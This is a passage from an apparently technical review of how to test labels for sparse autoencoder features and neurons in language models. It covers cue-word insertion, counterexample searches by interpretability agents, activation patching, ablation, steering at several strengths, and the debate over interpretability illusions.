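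The researchers then amplified the best feature for each concept and measured the effect on every concept at the model's last layer. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the unrelated ones. As the correlation between concepts rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average ratio for a standard SAE in Pythia-70M barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.31. For a TopK SAE, it fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma. Amplifying a feature that responded to only one concept often changed several others, even when the concepts were nearly independent in the data.

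They conclude that, with the right SAE design, correlated concepts may not be a concern until the correlation is nearly complete. This conclusion applies only to SAE training, because the language models had already learned from ordinary text, where positive sentiment and science do not consistently occur together. The probes confirmed that the models represented the concepts separately. The experiment therefore tests whether an SAE merges concepts that the model keeps separate, not what happens when concepts occur together in the model's own training data, as French and accented letters do.

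### Language or script

A language and its writing system are correlated, but researchers can separate them without a generator by writing the same sentence in another script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) does this with sentences translated into many languages. The researchers estimated how often each MLP neuron and SAE feature fires in each language and picked out the units that fire mostly in one. They then used a standard program to convert the non-Latin texts to Latin letters, once with accent marks and once without. They picked the units again for each version and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, which is $|A \cap B| / |A \cup B|$ for two sets $A$ and $B$.

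In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between a language's units in its own script and in Latin letters was typically below 0.3. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 0.3 share about 46% of their members, so some of the units were the same in both scripts. The overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English was close to zero, which rules out the model treating romanized text as English. Even the two romanized versions of Hindi, which differed only in accent marks, had largely different units.

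When Verma and colleagues kept the script but shuffled the words within each sentence, the overlap was often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese and Thai. Most of these units therefore don't depend on grammatical sentences, and noise in picking the units cannot explain most of the drop after romanization. The drop also isn't simply a failure to read romanized text, because the larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, translated it fairly well and still had low overlap.

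Many units with labels like "Hindi text" are therefore better described as "Hindi in Devanagari script". Units that fire in both scripts are better candidates for a language label, and a linear probe could predict a language's family and its grammatical and sound patterns best from those units. But romanizing a text also replaces familiar tokens with unfamiliar ones, so a unit might stop firing because the spelling is strange. Serbian allows a cleaner test because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters. A full crossed design would add a second language in the same script, such as Marathi, which shares Devanagari with Hindi.

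Shuffling is useful for the label "French text" too, because it checks whether the unit depends on French sentences or only on French words.

### Limits of grammatical controls

A tester cannot always vary grammar and meaning separately. This is easier with tense, because "So yesterday this man walks in" describes the past in the present tense, and "If I had a car" uses a past form for something that is not past. But negating a sentence nearly always reverses its meaning, so hardly any ordinary sentences would show whether a neuron responds to negative grammar or to denial. In that case, the tester can at most choose a label that covers both.

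Templates cover only a small part of a language. All 16 subject nouns in the agreement study's main template name human roles, such as "guard" and "senator", and the researchers found the failure with adverbs only because they deliberately varied the template. Mueller and colleagues also note that their generated sentences are far less varied than the text SAEs are usually trained on.

For natural text, a tester usually relies on a parser or tagger to find the construction, and these programs make mistakes. Suppose a construction occurs on 1% of tokens, and a parser finds 90% of the cases but wrongly flags 1% of the other tokens. A perfect detector of the construction would then appear to have a precision of 0.9, but its apparent sensitivity would be only

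$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.48,$$

because more than half of the flagged tokens are false alarms. The errors may not be random either. A parser that mistakes the nearest noun for the subject will make a nearest-noun neuron look like a subject neuron. Reading a sample of the cases where the parser and the neuron disagree would not catch this, since both make the same mistake, so the sample should include cases where they agree.

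## Inserting cue words and searching for counterexamples

Some claimed concepts, such as "reasoning", can't be defined by a word list or grammatical rule, so neither matched words nor a parser can test them. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the SAE features that some researchers call reasoning features fire more on this kind of text than on other text. But written reasoning also contains many stock phrases, such as "wait", "let me check" and "first, I need to", which could explain the difference.

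In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, researchers from Berkeley and San Francisco test such features in two stages. They insert cue words into ordinary text, and then have a language model search for inputs on which the label "reasoning" fails. They accept a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that contains reasoning and much less on other text.
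- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- It still fires when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words and keeps its logic.

### Choosing the candidates

The researchers used two collections of written reasoning, one of 1,000 hard mathematics problems and one of about 6,000 general questions, along with a broad collection of ordinary text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. For every feature they computed Cohen's $d$, this time for two separate groups of texts:

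$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

They kept the 100 features with the largest $d$ and repeated this for 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, using two sizes of Gemma 3 and a version of Llama 8B trained to reason. The average $d$ of the chosen features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they did separate the two kinds of text.

One result in the appendix already counts against many of the candidate features. For each of the six Gemma 3 layers, the researchers compared the 100 features chosen with mathematics problems and the 100 chosen with general questions. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 features. Two random lists of 100 from 16,384 features would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is not due to chance. But a feature for reasoning in general should rank high on both lists, and most candidates appeared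 on only one.

### Inserting a few words

The insertion test works as follows:

1. Rank the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on each, and do the same for pairs and triples of consecutive tokens.
2. Insert three of the ten highest-ranked tokens, or two pairs, or one triple, into 500 ordinary texts of 64 tokens. The researchers tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, or replacing random words with them.
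3. Compute $d$ between the altered texts and 500 unaltered ones, once for each way of inserting.
4. Classify the feature by the largest of the eight values.

The table gives the classes and the share of the 100 candidates that fell into each, across the 14 combinations.

| Class | Largest $d$ | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 6–16% |
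| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 10–55% |

In total, between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to the inserted words. The share was 43% for two combinations that used the older Gemma 2 models, and 95% and 96% when the researchers chose candidates by measures other than $d$. In eight of the 14 main combinations, the average effect of the inserted words was larger than the difference between reasoning and ordinary text that had made the features candidates.

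The lowest class of effect that counts as a response is weak. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text has a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 71% for a $d$ of 0.8. The share of large effects is therefore more informative. It depends heavily on the model, and was between 23% and 66% in the main combinations but at most 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

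Chance can explain very little here, even though the researchers took the largest of eight effects. With 500 texts in each group, $d$ has a standard error of about 0.06, so an insertion with no effect would reach 0.2 about once in 1,300 tries. Eight tries raise that to about one in 160. A bigger problem is that the researchers compared altered texts with unaltered ones, but not with texts into which they had inserted three unrelated tokens. For the combination they analysed in detail (layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, with mathematics problems), putting the tokens at the start of the text was the most effective method for 70% of features. Activations at the first few positions are unusual whatever the text, so some of the effect may come from the position and some from the disruption to the text.

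The same combination shows how a mean can exaggerate the effect. The mean activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so insertion closed almost the whole gap between the means. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the mean.

A large effect from inserting a cue word can show that the cue is enough to fire the feature, but not that the feature responds only to the cue. For example, a feature could respond both to "wait" and to reasoning that never uses the word. Testing for this requires examples of reasoning without the cue, because insertion only provides text that has the cue without the concept, like the non-apologies containing "sorry" in the crossed design. Insertion also makes no sense for concepts that the inserted words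 themselves carry. Adding "Golden Gate Bridge" to a recipe adds a mention of the bridge, so a feature for the bridge should fire on it.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

The study includes a theorem that suggests why SAEs would learn features for cues. Suppose that the activation vector on a reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v + b\,g,$$

where $v$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that differs from text to text. The random part stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of steps, and it spreads evenly over $m$ directions at right angles to $v$ and to each other. Suppose also that the SAE is ideal and has one feature for each of these directions.

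With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$, the best code shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller coordinate to zero. The cue is a single coordinate of size $a$, so it loses little. The varied part is spread over $m$ directions, so its typical coordinate has size $b/\sqrt{m}$, which drops below $\lambda/2$ as $m$ grows. With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the cue keeps 81% of its squared length for any $m$, while the varied part keeps about 59% over 10 directions, 15% over 100, and 0.02% over 1,000. The researchers prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, which can keep only a fixed number of the small coordinates.

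The theorem assumes that reasoning has no constant part of its own. If a model had one stable direction for "working through a problem step by step", an SAE could represent that direction as efficiently as the cue. The researchers present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it doesn't establish whether real models have such a direction.

### Writing the counterexamples

From each combination, the researchers then took up to 20 of the candidates that inserted words had not affected. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each candidate's top tokens and some strongly activating passages with the activation of every token. Gemini proposed what the feature responds to. In each round, it then wrote five ordinary texts that fitted its proposal and should activate the feature, and five paraphrases of the feature's top reasoning passages that should not.

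Let $M$ be the feature's highest activation on the reasoning texts. An ordinary text counted as a false positive if its highest activation exceeded $0.5M$, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below $0.05M$. The search stopped once it found three of each or after ten rounds. Based on all the evidence, Gemini then classified none of the 248 features from the 14 combinations as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. The result was the same for another 117 features from three more models.

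The appendix lists the counterexamples for 20 features of the smaller Gemma 3 model. Two respond to the phrase "First, I need to", and they fire just as readily when the sentence goes on to describe coring an apple or wiping a table. The insertion test had classed both as context-dependent, but it inserted at most three tokens at a time, so it could easily miss a five-token phrase. Another feature fires on abstract nouns such as "process" and "topic", including in a text about an editor marking up a page. It doesn't fire on a paraphrase that subtracts 27 from 100 and explains why the zeros require borrowing.

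Other counterexamples are less convincing. In one supposedly non-reasoning text, a speaker works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for the pre-drilled holes. In another, a speaker tries to determine whether a car's tyres need air. Many people would call both reasoning. Some of the false negatives have the opposite fault. For example, a passage that planned an answer about the ethics of AI became a plain statement that the main risks lie in data collection, with no reasoning steps left. Ravuru and Srivastava had a second model check each edit for changes of this kind, but here Gemini both wrote the texts and judged the feature.

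### How much a result of zero can show

If the 248 features were a random sample of such candidates, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.2% of all of them would pass the test. But that is a limit on features that pass, and a genuine reasoning feature might fail. If the test passes only a fraction $q$ of genuine features, the limit on genuine features becomes

$$\frac{1.2\%}{q},$$

which is 12% for $q = 0.1$. Nobody knows $q$, because neither the main study nor its appendices include a positive control, meaning a feature whose meaning is already well established and which ought to pass. A feature for another property of whole passages, such as their language or sentiment, would be a good choice. If such features also failed every time, the zero would say little about reasoning.

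The criteria are strict. Gemini could try up to 50 paraphrases per feature and needed three on which the feature did not fire. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of faithful paraphrases, roughly the average sensitivity of the features Tian and colleagues tested. The chance of at least three misses in 50 is then 89%, so a good feature would usually fail this part of the test if Gemini tried all 50.

In practice the searches were much shorter. Of the 153 features with published figures, 31% met the stopping rule (at least three successes out of five for both kinds of counterexample) in the first round. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 would miss three or more of five paraphrases less than 1% of the time. Gemini could pick the paraphrases most likely to work, so they aren't a fair sample, but the result suggests that many candidates failed often.

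The texts also limit the result. Sixty-four tokens are about 50 English words, too few for several steps of an argument, so a feature that fires when a model abandons a failed approach would rarely fire on them. The mathematics passages came from Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, so the Gemma models were processing reasoning they hadn't produced. The researchers confine their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features, or that some features respond to a mixture of cues and reasoning. Within that scope, there is strong evidence that a feature can't be called a reasoning feature just because it responds very differently to reasoning and ordinary text.

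### Using counterexamples to revise a label

A counterexample can also help to repair a label. If a feature labelled "planning" fires on a text about an editor's corrections, the researcher can look for what the text shares with the passages on planning, change the label, and test again. The researcher should broaden or replace the label when the feature fires on a text that doesn't fit it (a false positive), and narrow the label when the feature doesn't fire on a text that fits (a false negative). Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi devoted a 2025 paper to revising and falsifying explanations of SAE features.

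The label may end up describing only the examples tested. For one of the 20 published features, Gemini's final description was a set of words common in school problems and technical writing, such as "birds", "eggs", "interface", "tax" and "students". This description may be right, but a list like this can be extended to fit any collection of examples. Here too, scoring the final label on new texts guards against the problem.

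Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, hand the whole cycle to an agent. Their system, InterpAgent, does the following:

1. It proposes labels based on the feature's top-activating examples.
2. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should fire the feature and 12 matched texts that should not.
3. It runs the texts through the model and scores each label on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and Cohen's $d$.
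4. It looks at the measures on which a label did worst and writes a revised label, for up to four rounds.
5. It ranks the labels on each measure and keeps the one with the best average rank. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic.

In one example, the original label for a feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology and troubleshooting. The winning revision was informal French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Texts written for the new label activated the feature far more than their controls did ($d = 2.5$). For the original label, $d$ was zero. Adding French clearly improved the label, but all four revised labels still mention technology. Testing a few texts of informal French about cooking or football would show whether technology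 belongs in the label.

The scores for this feature are also noisy. Two of the revised labels give nearly the same description, that the feature detects colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. One has a $d$ of 2.2, but the other has a $d$ of −0.7, which means that the texts meant to activate the feature did so less than the controls. With 12 texts of each kind, a few unrepresentative sentences can change whether a label scores well or badly.

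### Do agents write better labels?

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label beat the original for 64% of features when the agent's language model was GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. They describe this as a consistent improvement, but each original was compared with four revised labels. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time.

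By that standard, the revisions by Gemini and Claude did no better than chance. Claude was tested on only 60 features, and its revisions won on 50 of them, where 80% would be 48. GPT-4o mini's revisions did worse than chance. Its original label won 37% of the time, and each of the four revisions won about 16% on average. A fairer test would compare the original label with only the final one, on texts that weren't used to write either. Revision is cheap, at about 0.6 cents per feature with GPT-4o mini.

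The system did better when tested against known answers. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran its search for relevant units on a small transformer trained to have very few non-zero weights. Other researchers had already identified four neurons in this model that handle quotation marks in Python code, and the search found two of them. One of the others fires on both single and double quotes, so we would not expect a search for neurons that distinguish the two kinds of quote to find it.

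Work on vision models gives clearer evidence that testing labels improves them. Ji and colleagues generated images from labels and measured how often the labeled neurons responded strongly. For neurons in the second-to-last layer of an image classifier, the average was 86% with labels from their method, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Their method keeps only neurons whose strongest responses are well above their typical response, so some of the gain may come from working on easier neurons.

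The best-controlled evidence comes from the 130 models with planted dependencies that Li and colleagues built to test their agent. Each model combines an object detector with a detector for some attribute, such as a beach background, and lowers the object's score when the attribute is missing. To score a description, the researchers generated ten images that should score high if the description is right and ten that should score low, then counted how many scored as expected. The agent that checked and revised its conclusions scored higher than a description written in one pass, an agent that ran experiments but did not check its conclusion, and the best of ten runs of that second agent.

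When a language model compared the descriptions of strong dependencies with the planted truth, it preferred the self-checking agent's description 59% to 62% of the time, a modest margin over the 50% that would mean no preference. The difference was larger in ten further models with two planted attributes. When a model required both attributes, the self-checking agent found both in four cases out of five, and the agent without self-checks never did. When either attribute was enough, the self-checking agent found both in only one case out of five. It tended to stop after finding one explanation that worked, which is a problem for polysemantic neurons because they have several unrelated triggers.

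### Problems in judging the agents

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) examines what happens when researchers judge an agent by whether it reproduces published findings. The study covers components larger than single neurons, mostly attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each move one kind of information between tokens. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, investigated components from six earlier studies. For each component, it formed hypotheses, wrote new prompts and swapped activations between prompts, running about 14 experiments. A simpler system gave the same language model a fixed set of results and asked it for an explanation in one pass.

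The two systems agreed with the published explanations about equally often. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust this comparison, so the extra experiments may still add something.

The published explanations are not always right. An earlier study described one attention head in a small Pythia model as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent that reported this accurately would lose points for disagreeing with the published explanation.

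The language model may also already know the answer. One of the six tasks concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". When asked directly, Claude could list the attention heads involved and their roles from memory. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, showed signs of knowing them too. Neither model's knowledge was obvious from the agent's reports, which mostly used different terms from the published study and still contained mistakes. For less famous tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

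To test whether the agent used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with randomly shuffled results. Performance fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so the agent cannot have relied on memory alone. Performance hardly changed at lower noise levels, which could mean that the agent relied partly on memory or that it could still detect the pattern.

Their third objection is that comparing final answers ignores the research behind them. The agent tested its hypotheses on new sentences, which the one-pass system could not do. This advantage would matter most when a label is wrong in an unfamiliar way, and a set of well-studied examples is unlikely to include such a label.

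A researcher can score a single neuron's label by how well it predicts the neuron's activations on new texts, without needing anyone else's label for comparison. Memorised labels could still help an agent with a popular public SAE, so it is safer to test agents on newly trained SAEs or on planted dependencies.

### Deciding in advance how many failures count

Any short description of a neuron will probably have exceptions, and a long enough search will find some of them, so finding three counterexamples means little without the number of attempts. Separating the search from the count fixes this. A person or an agent first searches for a kind of text on which the description might fail. The researcher then writes a fixed number of new texts of that kind, without looking at activations while writing, and measures how often the description fails.

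The researcher should state the claim as a rate before the test begins. Suppose the claim is that a feature fires on at least 80% of paraphrases that keep the reasoning. A feature that fires on exactly 80% would miss 10 of 50 new paraphrases on average. If the researcher rejects the label at 16 or more misses, they would wrongly reject it for such a feature about 3% of the time. The researcher should also decide beforehand what activation counts as firing and who judges whether a text has the concept. That person or model should not see the activations.

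A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how the search was done. Gemini found the phrase "First, I need to", which the insertion test had missed. Li and colleagues note that their agent inherits its language model's priors, which may explain why it did worse on unusual planted dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more when a man wears the apron. Such an agent may never test an explanation that is unlikely under those priors.

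A researcher can measure how good the searcher is by giving it labels that are known to be wrong. One could label the OPT neuron for variants of "school" as "education", for example, and see whether the search exposes the mistake. Suppose that half of all labels are wrong. If the searcher exposes 90% of the wrong ones and raises no false alarms, a label that survives the search has a 9% chance of being wrong:

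$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 0.09.$$

If the searcher exposes only 30% of them, the chance is about 41%, and surviving the search has barely improved on the starting odds.

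## Changing the neuron instead of the text

All the tests so far change the text and record a unit's activation, so they can show what the unit responds to but not whether the model uses it. Editing "the keys" to "the key" changes the activations of thousands of neurons, many of which may have no influence on the verb the model predicts. To find the ones that do, we need an intervention, which keeps the text fixed and changes a neuron's activation.

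### Copying a value from one input to another

After counting firings, Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with a given label also carry the labelled concept to the model's answer. For the label "years", the test works as follows:

1. Choose a task that the model always gets right and whose answer depends on the concept. Their example is the prompt "The year after Y is", which the model should complete with the following year.
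2. Run the model on a source input, "The year after 2000 is", and record the neuron's activation $z$.
3. Run the model on a base input, "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with $z$ and let the rest of the computation continue as usual.
4. Check whether the answer follows the source. If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the neuron does not carry the year, at least in this task.

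This is an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. Its main attraction is that $z$ is a value the neuron really takes on some input, not an arbitrary number. Let $M(s)$ be the model's run on source $s$, $M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)$ its run on base $b$ with the neuron's activation replaced, and $\tau$ the function that reads the answer from a run. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) over a set $P$ of input pairs is

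$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\,\#\{(b,s) \in P : \tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))\}.$$

Huang and colleagues mostly swapped many neurons at once. They grouped GPT-4's labels for about 80,000 neurons by the concept each label mentions (numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations) and wrote two tasks for each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons by GPT-4's confidence in the label and swapped the top $K$ percent. They ran two comparisons with the same number of neurons, one with neurons chosen at random and one with neurons that were highly active on the concept's tokens and less active on other tokens.

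On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. Explanations about numbers did better than random but still far worse than choosing neurons by their activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the 20% of neurons chosen by activation, more than a thousand of the layer's 6,400, accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

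The single-neuron result partly reflects how strict the test is. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every year, copying its value from 2000 to 2023 changes nothing, even if the model relies on the neuron to recognise that the token is a year. Testing that role requires swapping values between a year and another word, such as "college". IIA also ignores partial effects, such as a neuron moving the odds slightly towards 2001 without changing the answer, so it helps to report the change in log-odds as well, as Yao and colleagues did for verb agreement.

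A good swap should also leave unrelated answers unchanged. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests this with questions about cities. The test swaps the information about one attribute, such as the continent, and half of the questions ask about a different attribute, whose answer should stay the same. For continents in Gemma 2 2B, accuracy averaged over layers was 75% for directions optimised for the purpose, 66% for selected coordinates of the activation vector, 64% for selected SAE features, and 48% for the whole vector. Across the benchmark's tasks, SAE features were generally no better than coordinates.

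### Removing a feature

An SAE feature is not part of the model, so changing one takes an extra step. Let $h$ be the model's activation vector, $z$ the list of feature activations, $D$ the matrix whose columns are the output directions $d_i$, and $e$ the part of $h$ that the SAE fails to rebuild:

$$h = b + Dz + e.$$

The obvious edit changes $z$ to $z'$ and gives the model $b + Dz'$. But this also deletes $e$, and the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues could leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. The model's output might therefore get worse even if the feature is irrelevant. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend putting the error back:

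$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

With this version, an edit that changes no feature leaves $h$ exactly as it was. Ablation, which removes a feature by setting its activation to zero, becomes $h' = h - z_i d_i$. Steering adds a chosen amount $c$ of the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, whether or not the feature was active:

$$h' = h + c\,\frac{d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert}.$$

Even when the error is kept, $h'$ may not resemble any activation the model would normally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that some experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. This divergence can be harmless, but it can also set off computation that natural inputs never trigger.

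Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that stand for a single token, where the right label is clear (*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*). They picked features whose output direction closely matches one token's embedding, set each to zero wherever it fired, and measured the change in the model's score (logit) for that token. For comparison, they ablated other features of similar strength from the same SAE. Removing the single-token features lowered the score significantly more than removing the comparison features in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one SAE collection.

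Most of the effects were small. For features that stand for ordinary nouns, the largest group, the average drop was 0.063, which lowers the token's odds against any unaffected token by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41%. The measure is also narrow. A feature for "school" fires on the word itself, so the test mostly shows whether the model becomes less likely to write "school" again immediately. Recognising the word presumably matters more for predicting other words that might follow, such as "bus" or "uniform".

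The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature from the last quarter of the layers lowered its token's score 13 to 30 times as much as removing one from the first quarter. Early removals did more to disturb the layers in between, so a test that measures only the final output can understate what an early feature does.

### Steering at several strengths

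Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that steering with a feature at one typical strength, as researchers often do, is not enough to confirm its label. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", as in "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and collected 96 answers at each of five steering strengths.

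Without steering, 87.5% of the answers contained a disclaimer. Suppressing the feature at $c = -1000$ cut this to 3.1%, as expected from the label. But amplifying it at $c = +500$ also cut the rate, to 34.4%, and the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes when the feature normally fires, not what it controls. Unlike the context-binding features that Sun and colleagues described, whose meaning changes with the document, this feature has an effect that changes with the steering strength.

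The evidence for this reading is mixed. Only 12 of the 96 answers at $c = +500$ avoided repeating phrases and kept a normal variety of words, so much of the change may be damage. For a similar feature in Gemma 2 2B, $c = -200$ reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written as a collective "we" from 5.6% to 100%, with almost no loss of fluency. The fall in disclaimers supports the label, since suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, but the "we" is a side effect that the label doesn't predict. A planned screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no further coherent case, but it was unlikely to find one because the strengths that changed Qwen's style also broke its text.

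The usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and very short answers, flagged none of the answers at $c = +500$. A steering test therefore also needs a measure of word variety. In addition, it needs several strengths in both directions and random directions of the same length for comparison.

### Getting the right answer by the wrong path

An edit can also change the answer exactly as the label predicts, through a path that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when researchers patch a direction instead of a single neuron. Patching from input A into input B along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

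$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

The patch changes the answer only if the activation along $v$ differs between the two inputs and moving along $v$ affects the output. These two properties can come from unrelated parts of $v$. One part may vary with the input but affect nothing later in the network (a disconnected direction). Another may be able to affect the output but stay constant on all normal inputs (a dormant direction).

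Their toy network has three hidden neurons and simply copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The information travels through $h_3$. The network ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ is always zero. Now patch from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$:

1. The source is $(5,0,5)$ and the base is $(1,0,1)$, so their components along $v$ are $5/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$.
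2. The difference is $4/\sqrt2$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives $(2,2,0)$.
3. The patched vector is $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The answer follows the source perfectly, although $h_3$ still holds the value 1. The patch read the difference from a neuron that has no effect on the network's output and wrote it to one that is normally inactive.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced the signal about which name is repeated to attention heads before and after the MLP in layer 8, and had found no significant role for that MLP. Makelov and colleagues still used an optimiser to search the MLP for a direction that carried the signal. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed.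 A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

| What the patch replaced | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation in layer 8 | −8% |
| The learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% |
| A learned direction in the vector passed between layers | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that one that the next computation can read | 127.5% |

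Replacing the whole MLP activation slightly helped the right answer, but replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the preference for that answer. Most of that effect vanished without the disconnected part of the direction, which doesn't affect the MLP's output. The direction in the vector passed between layers kept nearly all of its effect without its disconnected part, and further tests supported it as part of the model's real mechanism. An MLP can have many disconnected directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small turns 3,072 activations into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the output.

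SAE features can have the same problem, because an SAE reads a feature along one direction and writes it along another. A single MLP neuron is probably safer, since the model itself computes and uses that number, though the swapped value may still be unnatural in combination with the values of the other neurons.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so even a faithful direction can have a large disconnected part and fail the test. In the toy network, they split the faithful direction $h_3$ and calculate that the part that can affect the output moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, instead of to 5.

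That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, makes the output 5, and the faithful direction passes. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)$ then passes too, because one direction completely determines the toy network's single output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

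Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 is too small. They regard the patches in the MLP as finding nothing, because they changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that moves the log-odds by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see whether a successful edit had depended on them. Three types of pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. With these types, on a task about "he" and "she", 81% to 100% of the successes of directions trained on the altered models came mainly from the planted pathways. The distance between the edited vector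 and natural ones did not show which successes were spurious.

Their best check holds later neurons within the ranges they show on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches depended on activity outside those ranges. That low figure doesn't rule out spurious effects from unusual combinations of normal values, because the check caught at most 2.6% of those, compared with 80% to 94% of the spurious successes in which single neurons left their normal range. The results support copying in natural values rather than searching for a direction that produces the desired answer.

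### When removing a used unit changes nothing

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a neuron is irrelevant because removing it doesn't change the model's answer. Suppose the right answer leads the wrong one by 4 points of log-odds, and two neurons each add 3 points to that lead. Without one neuron, the lead is 1 and the answer stays the same. Without both, it is −2 and the answer changes. Measuring the log-odds would reveal each neuron's contribution here, but not if the model had a backup, a component that is normally inactive and takes over after the removal. Makelov and colleagues note that, because of such backups, overwriting a feature the model uses may leave its predictions unchanged.

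Cho and colleagues measured a related kind of redundancy. After each ablation, they read a provisional prediction directly from the same layer and checked whether the word's rank stayed within about twice its previous value. It did for 96% to 98% of features in LlamaScope SAEs, and for 62% to 71% in GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models. They attribute the gap to how each collection was trained, but the collections also cover different language models. The rate was 91% for GemmaScope features on Gemma 3 1B, so the model seems to matter as well.

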